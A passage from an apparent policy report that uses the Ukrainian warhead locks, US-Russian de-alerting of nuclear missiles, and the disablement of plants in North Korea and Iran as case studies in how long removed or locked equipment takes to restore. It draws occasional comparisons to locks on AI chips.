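An unlocked missile also has to be able to hit a useful target. A 1991 Harvard study, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Handling the 'Nukes' Still Based in Ukraine*, concluded that Ukraine lacked the satellite data and skills to aim the missiles at anything but the United States, though it could eventually acquire both. The SS-24 had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres, so it could not threaten European Russia. The SS-19 had been tested at ranges of about 1,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from the silos at Khmelnytskyi to Moscow. But the SS-19s would reach the end of their service life in 1998, and they ran on toxic, corrosive liquid fuel.

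### A host that built missiles

Unlike the countries that hosted American bombs, Ukraine had engineers who had helped build the locked equipment. Monolit, a company in Kharkiv, made command hardware for Soviet missiles, including the devices that blocked unauthorised access. The Pivdenmash factory in Dnipropetrovsk built the SS-24s. The guidance systems for the SS-24s came from Russia, but the Ukrainian company Khartron had designed guidance for other Soviet missiles. According to unconfirmed reports, Moscow sent warhead designs to a Ukrainian missile bureau in late 1991 for a joint project.

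Ukraine lacked most of what it would need to keep the weapons in service. It had uranium mines and fifteen power reactors, but it could not enrich uranium, extract plutonium from spent fuel or manufacture warheads. It had no launch site for the satellites that would supply targeting data and early warning. Its foreign ministry expected the warheads to reach the end of their service life within five to ten years, and calculated that reprocessing their nuclear material would then cost $400–500 million a year.

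In mid-1993 Ukraine's space agency studied what an independent arsenal would require, including a new control and guidance system for the SS-24s, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory. A former director recalled that the agency thought all three were possible for about $3 billion. *Denuclearization Again* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) cites a 1993 study by Ukrainian scientists, which estimated that centrifuge production and enrichment alone would take five to seven years. On these figures, Ukraine could have opened the locks in months but would have needed years to replace the warheads.

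### How the warheads left

Ukraine had promised in December 1991 to give up its strategic weapons by the end of 1994, but it soon began to attach conditions. In early 1992 Kravchuk stopped the shipments of tactical weapons, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying them. He resumed them after Yeltsin agreed that Ukrainian representatives could check. In May Ukraine became a party to START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range forces. In an attached protocol, Ukraine promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons.

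Parliament was in less of a hurry. By late 1992 some members were calling Ukraine a "temporary nuclear power", and the government claimed to own the warheads' components. Talks with Russia failed in September 1993 over the word "all". The Russian draft required Ukraine to hand over all warheads, but the Ukrainians wanted to transfer only those covered by START, which they read as excluding the 46 SS-24s. In November parliament ratified START but rejected the clause on joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It offered to lift its reservations in return for security guarantees and compensation.

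Some of the proposals would have disabled the missiles without sending the warheads to Russia. Blair suggested storing them in Ukrainian depots under joint monitoring. In May 1993 Ukraine's ambassador gave the Americans his government's proposals for taking warheads off the missiles, according to a US government *Ukraine Chronology*.

The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed a settlement on 14 January 1994. Russia would take the warheads and give Ukraine fuel for its power stations in exchange for the uranium and plutonium in them, and the United States would cover the cost. Negotiators could set a price because Ukrainian scientists with old Soviet clearances knew how much material each type of warhead contained. By July Ukraine had sent 307 strategic warheads to Russia.

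In November parliament voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 5 December, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia signed assurances that they would respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads crossed into Russia in May 1996, and the last silo was destroyed in 2001.

### Did the lock buy time, or did politics decide?

The dates only partly support the view that the controls kept the weapons unusable long enough for diplomats to reach a settlement. If Ukraine had begun work at independence, it would have gained control by mid-1993 even on the slowest estimate, about seven months before the January 1994 agreement and nearly three years before the last warheads left. The locks lasted because Ukraine did not make a full effort to defeat them, and their strength cannot explain why it held back.

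There are hints that Ukraine began trying to gain operational control of the warheads. The Russian military and the CIA reportedly noticed Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system in 1993, but Sinovets and Budjeryn found these reports hard to corroborate or to distinguish from Russian efforts to raise the alarm. The Federation of American Scientists states that Ukraine at first announced an intention to obtain operational control. But Kravchuk and Yuriy Kostenko, a minister who led the resistance to quick disarmament, later said that nobody had seriously considered it. Anatoliy Lopata, a former chief of the general staff, said that the staff never received orders to prepare options. All three were speaking more than twenty years later, so their accounts are useful but not conclusive.

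The other reading is that Ukraine lacked a motive. Budjeryn and Sinovets argue that its leaders saw the weapons as bargaining chips and rarely discussed using them to deter Russia. The one prominent advocate of a deterrent, General Volodymyr Tolubko, wanted to operate it jointly with Russia, the country most of his colleagues feared. Keeping the weapons would also have invited sanctions and endangered the supply of Russian fuel for reactors that provided about 30% of Ukraine's energy.

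Public opinion fits this account less well. In a 1993 poll reported by Euromaidan Press, 45.3% of Ukrainians preferred nuclear status and 35% disarmament. That year the American scholar John Mearsheimer published an article urging Ukraine to keep a deterrent. When someone distributed a translation in parliament with a rebuttal, members asked for 70 more copies of the article and none of the rebuttal. A master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Ukraine: Independent Nuclear Weapons Capability Rising*, predicted that Ukraine would keep the SS-24s and take control of them.

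Parliament's conduct is better evidence of Ukraine's intentions than the poll. It set conditions on START in November 1993 and dropped them after the January 1994 agreement met some of them, although it did not agree to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until late 1994. A government determined to keep a deterrent would have had little reason to accept compensation for the warheads.

Maintenance also mattered, but probably less than some accounts suggest. Ukraine depended on Russia to service the warheads, and Kravchuk said it could become "a hostage of its own missiles". But Russia depended on Pivdenmash to service its SS-18s, so the two countries could have traded services. The $3 billion was a heavy burden for a collapsing economy, though Sinovets and Budjeryn note that India, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons from a weaker technical base and despite economic hardship.

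The two readings also overlap, because the Russian-run controls affected the politics. Volodymyr Vasylenko, who helped draft Ukraine's 1990 declaration of sovereignty, explained that the technology and control systems would tie any Ukrainian nuclear force to Russia's, so a nuclear Ukraine could not be fully independent. For people who agreed, the locks were a reason to get rid of the weapons. The locks also meant that Ukraine could not become a nuclear power without taking a deliberate and probably visible step. In December 1992 the foreign ministry told Western embassies that Ukraine had refrained from seeking control of the explosive devices, and in the same document it claimed that Ukraine owned their parts. That position would have been much harder to defend without the locks.

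The best-supported conclusion is that the lock kept the weapons out of use while the parties argued, but that Ukraine could eventually have overcome it if it had tried and Russia had not intervened. Locks on AI chips might delay a comparable host country for less time, because Ukraine would have needed new targeting data, and later new warheads, before its unlocked missiles were of lasting use, whereas an unlocked chip can go back to training as soon as its cluster is running.

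Ukraine lost the potential to use the arsenal only when the warheads were removed. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 despite its Budapest assurances, and by the second half of that year support in Ukraine for regaining nuclear status had risen to 49.3%. If the warheads had still been in the country behind Russian codes, the old estimates of 6 to 18 months would have become relevant again. Because the warheads were gone, Ukraine would have had to start by building an enrichment plant.

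## Taking nuclear missiles off alert: software changes, safety pins and removed warheads

During the 1990s the United States and Russia changed the target settings on their nuclear missiles, disabled some missiles inside their silos, and debated taking the warheads off others. Each country kept its missiles and everything it needed to restore them, so these measures did not have to stop a country determined to reverse them. Their value depended on how long reversing them would take and whether the other side would notice when crews began.

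The case for delaying launches rested on the danger of a false alarm. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw an unidentified rocket rising off the coast of Norway and alerted President Yeltsin. They took about eight minutes to establish that it was heading out to sea, only a few minutes before the deadline for responding to an attack. The rocket was a scientific probe, and Norway had given notice of the launch weeks earlier. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) estimated that the United States and Russia could fire more than 5,000 warheads at each other within half an hour. Both countries relied on "launch on warning", firing after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads land.

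Blair and his colleagues wanted to make nuclear missiles slower to launch. Karas (2001), at Sandia, replied sceptically in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, judging each proposal by its cost, its visibility to the other side and its effect in a crisis. Blair's later *De-alerting Strategic Forces* gave a separate time for each option.

| Measure | Time to reverse | Who gives it | How the other side could check |
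|---|---|---|---|
| Changing target settings, as in 1994 | Seconds; minutes | Blair and colleagues; Karas | No agreed method |
| Deeper changes to targeting | Many hours | Blair | Hardly at all |
| Opening safety switches in silos | About 24 hours for most of the force, with a similar step on submarines | Blair | Inspections, with modest confidence |
| Disabling a missile's power or guidance | Hours, or at most days | Karas | Sample inspections and sensors on silo doors |
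| Moving warheads to neighbouring silos | Days to weeks | Blair | Monitoring of both warheads and missiles |
| Removing warheads to storage | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for tens or hundreds | Karas | Satellites and sample inspections |

### What the 1994 agreement changed

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic missiles would no longer have targets in each other's countries. In their statement, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), they said this would end nearly half a century in which the two forces had operated day to day as adversaries.

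The change was to the missiles' targeting data. Three of the four American missile types held no target information afterwards, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The older computers in the Minuteman III needed a constant reference for alignment, so the Air Force gave those missiles targets in the open ocean. Launch crews stayed on duty and could reload the old targets.

US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, accepted detargeting for that reason. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes the command's view that detargeting had "no deterrent or war fighting impact" and that the missiles could return to their targets within minutes. *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort*, in The Moscow Times, suggests that the Minuteman IIIs would take longer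 because each warhead had its own fixed target, but Strategic Command was better placed to know.

The command did expect some benefit if a missile was launched by accident, since it would fall in the sea. Even this was doubtful for Russian missiles. Blair and colleagues wrote that one launched without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its wartime target.

Neither country let outsiders confirm the new settings. Critics cited by the Arms Control Association said that nobody could verify the agreement. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* reports that Russian analysts had raised the same objection before the agreement took effect. Even if an inspector had been allowed to read a guidance computer, the crew could have reloaded it as soon as the inspector left.

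In 1997 Yeltsin unexpectedly announced that Russia would remove the "warheads" from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly corrected him, saying that Russia would only stop aiming the missiles at those countries. By the estimates above, removing the warheads would have taken weeks to reverse, while the missiles could be re-aimed in seconds or minutes.

Software changes can be made harder to undo. Blair later proposed changing the targeting so thoroughly that restoring it would take many hours. He also proposed removing quick-launch and massive-attack options from the war plans, which would take many days to reverse. He gave these proposals only qualified support because the other side would find them hard to verify. A state that kept a hidden copy of the old data and plans could presumably restore them much sooner.

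### Pins in the silos

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush ordered American strategic bombers to stand down from alert. He also ended the alert for 450 Minuteman II missiles and for the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines, all of which the United States was due to scrap under START. Bush chose not to wait for negotiations, and the stand-down took only a few days. A week later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, ordered his military to deactivate more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines.

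The Air Force unloaded the bombers' weapons and stored them. The bombers had once been ready to take off within 15 minutes. They can still take off within 24 hours, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016).

On the Minuteman IIs, crews pinned open the switches that allow the rocket motors to ignite. While a switch is open, a launch command from the control centre has no effect. To restore the missile, a maintenance crew has to enter the silo, remove the pin and close the switch by hand. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites a warning that an attacker might tap into the thousands of miles of cable linking control centres to silos. Neither such an attacker nor a disloyal officer in the control centre could launch a pinned missile.

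The need to visit every silo also determines how long it takes to put the missiles back on alert. If each crew needed two hours per silo, including travel, 50 crews would restore 500 missiles in 20 hours, and 100 crews would do it in 10. Restoring target settings doesn't require these visits, since crews can reload the settings for many missiles from their control centres.

Inspectors can easily see a safety pin, but it is harder for them to tell whether it keeps the missile from launching. Karas pointed out that, without detailed design information, they could not be sure that the disabled part had no backup. Revealing the design would expose military secrets, as it would for a permissive action link. Inspectors who came once a month could also easily miss work that took a day.

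One answer is to monitor the silos continuously. In a 2003 report from the research organisation RAND, David Mosher, Lowell Schwartz and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce the danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch. *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), a seminar summary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that Mosher found continuous monitoring particularly compelling. Heat, noise, motion and video sensors around each silo would feed a data module, which would send their readings over several land and satellite lines to a monitoring centre in the other country. Mosher thought the system would be cheap and hard to disable, since it would keep working if one sensor or line failed. He also wanted time to test it, because it must not produce false alarms.

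Karas suggested something similar for silo doors. This approach works only if crews cannot reach the disabled part any other way. For mobile missiles kept in garages, he worried that people carrying tools or small components might get in through a wall, floor or ceiling. A warhead would be harder to bring in unnoticed. Small parts are cheaper to remove and store than large ones, but easier to put back in secret.

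### Warheads in storage

The United States preferred warhead removal for missiles that Russia was due to scrap under the START II treaty. Removing warheads takes longer to reverse than inserting safety pins, and Blair and colleagues expected the work to be visible to satellites.

The time needed to put the warheads back depends more on logistics than on the missile. Karas thought the bottleneck would be reinstalling the warheads, not transporting them. He quoted an earlier judgement by Blair that the United States had so few trained crews, loading bays and special vehicles that restoring its whole land-based force would take years. A government could shorten that delay by buying vehicles and training crews, without touching the missiles. To estimate the re-enablement time, an inspector would therefore have to count the loading equipment as well as the warheads. For an AI cluster, the inspector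 would likewise have to count the tools and technicians available to reassemble it.

Russian experts objected that Russia lacked storage for so many warheads. Vladimir Belous, a Russian analyst whom Karas quotes, added that each new storage site would cost several million dollars and that every missile would need an electronic dummy warhead so that crews could keep monitoring the missile's condition. Karas was not entirely persuaded, since Russia had already agreed to deactivate most of the missiles concerned. He argued that if a missile was due to be scrapped, the lack of a dummy would be a further sign that nobody meant to restore it.

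The Russians considered cheaper options:

- removing the battery that powers the guidance system in flight
- replacing the pointed nose cone with a flat cover, under which the missile could not fly
- disabling the mechanism that opens the massive silo lid, so that only heavy equipment could lift it

Another suggestion was to cover the silo lid with a pile of rocks that would take a bulldozer to clear. Karas doubted that satellite pictures would prove the lid was blocked, because a state might fake the pile or make it small enough for the lid to push aside. Crews would also have to clear the rocks for every repair, and the ageing Russian missiles needed many.

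Inspectors could confirm that warheads were still off the missiles by opening a random sample of silos, as START already allowed. If a state had secretly reloaded 50 of 500 missiles, inspectors who opened ten silos would miss all 50 about a third of the time, while those who opened 30 would miss them about 4% of the time. Karas noted that the number of inspections needed depends on how many reloaded missiles would give a state an advantage and how soon it could reload that many. If it could reload one or more a day and gain an advantage within weeks, the other side would need many inspections.

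Karas saw little extra benefit in guarding the removed warheads. The host might have spares elsewhere, so inspectors would still have to look at the missiles. Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals that could report by encrypted satellite link whether anyone had replaced a missing component.

Taking missiles off alert also helps against insiders, because it reduces the number of units that can launch at once and gives the central authorities time to regain control of a rebellious one. But Karas warned that warheads moved around on vehicles to protect them from attack would be easier to steal, and that commanders might pay less attention to weapons they no longer used every day. Blair thought locked central depots offered the best protection against theft.

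### The race to re-arm

Suppose a crisis begins after both countries have removed their warheads. One starts to reload, perhaps only as a precaution, and the other sees this and does the same. The side that finishes first could attack while its rival's missiles are still empty, so each has a reason to hurry and perhaps to strike early.

American officials have repeatedly used this argument against de-alerting. Kristensen and McKinzie trace it to General Colin Powell, who warned two years before the 1991 stand-down that loading naval nuclear weapons during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. In 1999 Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress that steps to restore the missiles "could very easily set off a dangerous chain of events". He added that many of the other options were impossible to verify. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear policy review kept the missiles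 on alert partly because an adversary might attack before the United States had finished restoring them.

The two forces were also built differently, so a race to reload was unlikely to be even. If each side reloaded one missile a day, Russia could start with its SS-18s, which carried ten warheads each, and have 300 warheads ready after 30 days. The United States, using Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, would have 90. Karas estimated that destroying a silo would take more than one warhead, probably about two, so Russia's 300 could threaten roughly 150 silos. But the United States could put its bombers back on alert within days, and they could attack Russian bases during the reloading. Each government would therefore have reason to think the other was ahead.

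Kristensen and McKinzie call the race argument a "straw man", because both countries already plan to send out more submarines, disperse their forces and load more warheads in a crisis. Blair goes further, arguing that the existing forces are more prone to a race than well-designed de-alerted ones would be. They are right that high alert does not prevent a race, but a force with nothing ready to fire has more to lose if the other side is ready first. Kristensen and McKinzie also note that none of the reductions since 1991 had proved destabilising. That record is encouraging, although no nuclear crisis between the two countries had tested it.

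A second reply is to make the delays equal, which Karas treats as a requirement for any stable scheme. This may favour shorter delays, because if both sides can restore their missiles within hours and each can see the other begin, neither has long to exploit a lead. The Union of Concerned Scientists quotes a 2012 report, from a group chaired by former Strategic Command head General James Cartwright, which recommended giving leaders 24 to 72 hours. Safety switches or disabled parts could delay a launch by about that long, whereas removing warheads would take far longer to reverse and give one side more time to gain a lead.

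Taking only some missiles off alert makes a race to restore them less consequential. RAND's options included reducing the readiness of 150 silo missiles, about a third of the American total, within the first year, and holding off on fuller measures until relations had improved. Karas saw the most promise in disabling weapons that both sides had already agreed to scrap, which a government would have little reason to race to restore.

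The strongest reply is to keep some weapons where the other side cannot destroy them. Under the plan by Blair and colleagues, six American submarines carrying up to 576 warheads in total would stay hidden at sea. Even if Russia reloaded all its missiles, it would still face a devastating response, so the United States would not need to hurry. They accepted that military leaders might also insist on keeping a few hundred warheads on high alert until Britain, France and China joined in.

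The hidden submarines would not need to be ready to launch immediately. Many American submarines at sea already needed about 18 hours of preparation, including removing plates from the launch tubes, and the plan would have required at least 24 hours for all those at sea. Karas found no plausible way for Russia to verify this delay.

The arrangement would also have protected Russia less well. Russia usually had only two missile submarines on patrol, carrying between 128 and 400 warheads, and a few truck-mounted missiles hidden in the field. Karas pointed out that if those submarines took a day to prepare, American forces would have more time to find and disable them.

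### When slow reversal steadies a crisis

Karas compares the two countries to gunslingers at a poker table. If both wear guns, each must be ready to draw first when a quarrel starts. If they have left their guns with the barkeeper, they can still collect them and fight outside, but they have time on the way to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for.

The comparison assumes that each man can see the other get up, that both guns are equally far away, and that neither man can shoot the other on the way to the bar. Similarly, a long delay makes a nuclear crisis more stable when each side would detect early that the other was putting its missiles back on alert, neither could finish much sooner than the other, and an attack could not destroy the weapons in storage. Leaders then have time to correct a false alarm or negotiate.

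Without those conditions, a longer delay can make matters worse. Blair regarded putting all warheads into a few depots as a step towards abolishing them, but he was most cautious about this measure because a rival that secretly restored even a few weapons might destroy an entire stockpile on the ground. Before anyone completed such a scheme, he wanted inspectors to account for every warhead, the other nuclear powers to join, and all parties to agree on strict rules for restoring weapons. He also suggested limits on conventional forces, which a country could use to attack an opponent's depots or loading equipment while rearming itself.

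His intermediate design tried to avoid the problem by spreading the warheads out. In the American version, 225 silos would hold unarmed Minuteman missiles and 225 neighbouring silos would hold their warheads. Submarines would carry warheads and missiles in separate tubes. With some bomber weapons stored at their bases, this would leave a reserve of about 500 warheads that no small surprise attack could eliminate. The scheme provides less delay, since the warheads are close to their missiles, but it also reduces the fear of being caught unprepared.

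If a state restarted an AI cluster, the cluster could not by itself destroy a rival's stored parts, as a nuclear missile could. The rival would worry about the state's head start in training and about what the finished system might do. It could respond by restarting its own machines or by attacking the cluster before training was complete.

A long delay could also encourage conventional war. Karas observed that if nuclear weapons were weeks from use, such a war might seem less dangerous, and an aggressor might try to seize territory before the other side could make a credible nuclear threat.

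## Parts removed from reactors and centrifuge halls in North Korea and Iran

North Korea in 2007 and Iran in 2015 removed parts from their nuclear plants while foreign inspectors watched, and both later put parts back or made new ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, recorded much of this. The two cases are therefore the best evidence of how long physical removal lasts once the host country decides to reverse it.

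### Twelve steps at Yongbyon

North Korea produced its plutonium at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex north of Pyongyang. One plant there made uranium fuel rods, a small reactor turned some of the uranium into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant extracted the plutonium from the spent rods. The reactor could produce about six kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

*North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* outlines the phased deal that North Korea made in February 2007 with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. North Korea would first shut down the complex in return for fuel oil, then disable the plants and declare its nuclear activities in return for more energy aid and relief from some American sanctions. According to the IAEA (2007), inspectors confirmed in July that five facilities had shut down, and put seals on them.

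The parties still had to decide what "disable" meant. The Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* mentions drilling holes or pouring concrete in key areas. World Nuclear News reported that Christopher Hill, the American negotiator, wanted a restart of the plants to take North Korea at least a year. The negotiators settled on milder steps, mostly removing and storing equipment.

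Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, inspected the Yongbyon complex on 14 February 2008. His *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (2008) lists twelve steps, as officials there defined them.

| Plant | Step | Progress by 14 February 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication | 1. Remove and store three tanks for dissolving uranium ore concentrate | Done |
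| | 2. Remove and store seven conversion furnaces, with their bricks and sand | Done |
| | 3. Remove and store two casting furnaces, their vacuum system and eight lathes | Done |
| | 4. Store nearly five tons of uranium powder in bags under IAEA monitoring | Done |
| Reactor | 5. Cut out sections of pipe from the outer cooling loop | Done |
| | 6. Strip the wooden interior from the cooling tower | Done |
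| | 7. Unload 8,000 spent fuel rods | 1,440 unloaded |
| | 8. Remove and store the mechanisms that drive the control rods | Waiting for step 7 |
| Reprocessing | 9. Cut the cable and remove the drive of the trolley that brings in spent fuel | Done |
| | 10. Cut two of the four steam lines | Done |
| | 11. Remove the crane and door actuators that let fuel rods in | Done |
| | 12. Remove the drives of the machines that cut open the fuel cladding | Done |

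The United States counted eleven steps, eight of them complete. Its list left out the bagged powder and combined steps 5 and 6. It also added the step of making North Korea's stock of fresh fuel rods unusable, which North Korea refused to do without further concessions.

North Korea kept all the equipment it removed. The IAEA sealed and monitored the plants, American technicians supervised the work, and radiation detectors built at Los Alamos tracked the fuel rods as they left the reactor. Hecker concluded that North Korea could reverse every step, but not without the inspectors knowing. The seals also stopped the staff from maintaining the equipment, so the plants would become harder to restart the longer they stood idle.

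Hecker expected restarting the whole complex to take 6 to 12 months with about a quarter of the fuel unloaded, or 12 to 18 months if North Korea finished unloading and also disabled or sold its fresh fuel. Restarting the reprocessing plant alone would take "a matter of months".

Much of the delay depended on the fuel. North Korea had less than a quarter of the finished rods needed to load the reactor. It also had about 12,000 bare uranium rods made for a larger reactor, which its engineers could adapt in close to a year. Bending these rods would have added several months to a restart, and selling them about a year.

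North Korea also used the pace of the work to bargain. It first unloaded 80 rods a day, then slowed to 30 because the other governments had delivered only 200,000 of the promised million tons of fuel oil or its equivalent.

### How North Korea reversed the steps

In June 2008 North Korea submitted its declaration and blew up the cooling tower in front of invited reporters (World Nuclear News, *Yongbyon cooling tower demolished*). The agreement then stalled over how to verify the declaration and when the United States would remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

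In September North Korea began to undo the disablement. It asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant, and inspectors finished doing so on 24 September. According to the IAEA (2008), North Korea said it would bring nuclear material into the plant within a week and barred inspectors from returning to it.

This first reversal lasted only a few weeks. In October the United States took North Korea off the terrorism list, and disablement resumed. Dawn's *North Korea revives disabling nuclear plan, says US* reports an American spokesman's statement that the seals were back on, the equipment was "back where it had been", and 60% of the rods were out of the reactor. Hecker's later slides (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2022) give the total removed as about 6,000 of the 8,000 rods, with workers removing 15 a day.

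The second reversal was final. After the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch in April 2009, North Korea left the talks and, on 14 April, ordered the inspectors out. On 25 April it announced it had begun reprocessing the spent fuel, and in November it said it had finished by the end of August, but no inspectors were there to confirm either date.

Step 7 had made this easier. Unloading the reactor delayed its restart but also moved thousands of plutonium-bearing rods into a cooling pool on the same site. Hecker had estimated the rods contained 10 to 12 kilograms of plutonium. He had urged the other governments to let North Korea reprocess the fuel once more under IAEA supervision and then ship out the plutonium, because moving 50,000 kilograms of highly radioactive fuel would be a monumental job. North Korea reprocessed the rods without supervision and kept the plutonium.

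The reactor stayed off for another four years. On 2 April 2013 North Korea vowed to restart it (AP, 2013), and by the end of August satellite pictures showed steam rising from the site. North Korea's engineers used water from the nearby Kuryong River instead of rebuilding the cooling tower.

North Korea had found another way to make bomb material. In November 2010 officials at Yongbyon showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. The hall was in a building at the fuel plant from which workers had removed equipment during disablement. In 2008 foreign ministry officials in Pyongyang had told Hecker that North Korea had no enrichment programme.

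### Iran's centrifuges in Hall B

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect more than a hundred in a cascade. Cascades that enrich uranium to a few per cent for power stations can also enrich it to the roughly 90% that bombs usually require.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to remove about 13,000 of its more than 19,000 installed centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. It would keep 6,104, with 5,060 at its main enrichment plant at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain.

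Iran removed its oldest centrifuges quickly. In the first four weeks after 18 October 2015, technicians took 4,112 of these IR-1 machines out of Hall A at Natanz. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* gives the average as 147 a day. At that rate, removing all 13,000 centrifuges would take about three months. Technicians removed only six of the newer and more powerful IR-2m machines a day.

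The technicians put the machines in Hall B of the same plant. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that by 16 January the excess centrifuges at Natanz were in that hall under continuous monitoring, along with pipework and other equipment. Iran also had to move machines from Fordow to Natanz. A year later, Amano (2017) confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal* that Iran had finished removing the excess equipment from Fordow.

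Inspectors could visit Natanz daily and used electronic seals that reported their status. They counted and numbered Iran's rotor tubes and bellows, the spinning parts that are hardest to make, and monitored the machines that produced them. Iran went beyond storage at one small cascade in the pilot plant there, where its technicians removed the rotors and electrical systems and injected epoxy resin into the pipes.

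### Refitting old machines and building new ones

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in stages. On 8 September 2019, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it would reinstall the pipes for two cascades in the pilot plant, each with 164 advanced centrifuges, according to an IAEA report from that month (2019). Iran had moved the same numbers of the same two types of centrifuge from the pilot plant to Hall B under the deal.

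Inspectors returned on 25 September, 17 days after the letter. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), technicians were still laying pipes but had already begun installing centrifuges.

Monitoring worked as intended in this case. The inspectors knew where the machines were, received notice that Iran would reinstall them, and watched the work begin. They could not stop it, because the machines were in an Iranian building and Iran was acting openly. If another country had held the machines, Iran would have had to recover them or build replacements.

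Storing the parts abroad would not have stopped Iran from building replacements, which it could already do in 2019. The day before the visit to the pilot plant, inspectors found that Iran was making rotor tubes using some carbon fibre that the IAEA was not monitoring. The inspectors could still watch the tubes being made, but they no longer controlled the supply of material.

Sending material abroad has a limited effect if the country can replace it, as Iran's uranium shows. To get below the deal's limit of 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas, Iran could dilute its stock or ship the excess out of the country. But it still had centrifuges and could make more of them and more enriched uranium, so by June 2025 it had almost ten tonnes of enriched uranium.

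Building new machines took longer than refitting stored ones. An Iranian law passed in December 2020 called for 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges, a more powerful type, by late 2021. Iran had deployed only about 545 by late May 2022, according to Albright and Burkhard's *Video Walk-Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022). Iran was also filling the main hall at Natanz with advanced machines. Inspectors at one point counted up to 1,044 IR-2m and 348 IR-4 centrifuges there, according to Crisis Group.

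By June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at three plants, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). That was slightly more than it had before the deal, and many were more powerful models. The reversal took six years from the first breach, but Iran spent much of that time negotiating and did not always build as fast as it could.

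### Expected and actual delays

| Equipment | Expected delay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon reprocessing plant | "A matter of months", according to Hecker | North Korea announced that it had started 11 days after ordering inspectors out in 2009 |
| Yongbyon reactor | 6 to 12 months, or up to 18 with further steps, according to Hecker | Steam appeared about five months after the 2013 announcement |
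| Yongbyon cooling tower | A year to rebuild the interior, according to the chief engineer | North Korea used river water instead |
| Iranian enrichment | At least a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, the aim of the American negotiators | About 12 days by February 2023, according to a Pentagon official |

All these delays turned out shorter than expected, but the forecasts and outcomes aren't entirely comparable. North Korea had begun restoring the reprocessing plant in September 2008, so its workers had some practice and may have had little left to do the following April. At the reactor, they had four years without inspectors to prepare fuel and repair pipes before the government announced a restart. Iran's 12-day figure reflects what it could do after years of rebuilding, whereas the original one-year estimate was based on Iran starting from the limits in the deal.

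The forecasts assumed conditions that the host could change. Hecker's longer estimate for the reactor depended on North Korea disabling or selling its fresh fuel, which it never did. An estimate of re-enablement time made when the parts are removed will therefore become too long if the host can prepare in secret, and may become too short if the equipment decays, as the engineers at Yongbyon feared.

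In both countries the government itself reversed the removal, so it didn't need a disloyal guard or technician. The inspectors' job was to warn other governments, which they could do only while they had access.

### When the cameras came down

Iran restricted inspections in several steps. In February 2021 it stopped carrying out the deal altogether and no longer let inspectors into its centrifuge workshops. Cameras continued to record, but Iran kept the recordings.

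In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged IAEA equipment and destroyed some data. Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, but an IAEA report on the workshops (2022) states that the agency could not rule out production before then. In January 2022 Iran moved the work to Esfahan, where the IAEA installed new cameras but could not see the recordings (2022).

On 8 June 2022, the day the IAEA's board censured Iran over undeclared nuclear material, Iran asked the agency to remove the extra monitoring equipment installed under the deal. Inspectors took down 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems over three days and stored them under seal at the Iranian sites, according to the IAEA (2022). About 40 cameras remained, Gambrell (2022) reported in *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*, but they did not cover the production of centrifuge parts.

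Inspectors call an unbroken record of where equipment is "continuity of knowledge". If a camera records 1,000 machines for a year and then stops recording for a month, a later count of 1,000 does not show that the host made no others during that month. In a 2022 report, the IAEA warned that almost two years without monitoring would seriously affect its ability to re-establish its knowledge. By 2025 it had concluded that it could not restore its record of centrifuge production and stocks.

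Inspectors could still count the machines installed at declared plants until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran signed an agreement in Cairo in September to resume inspections but terminated it in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

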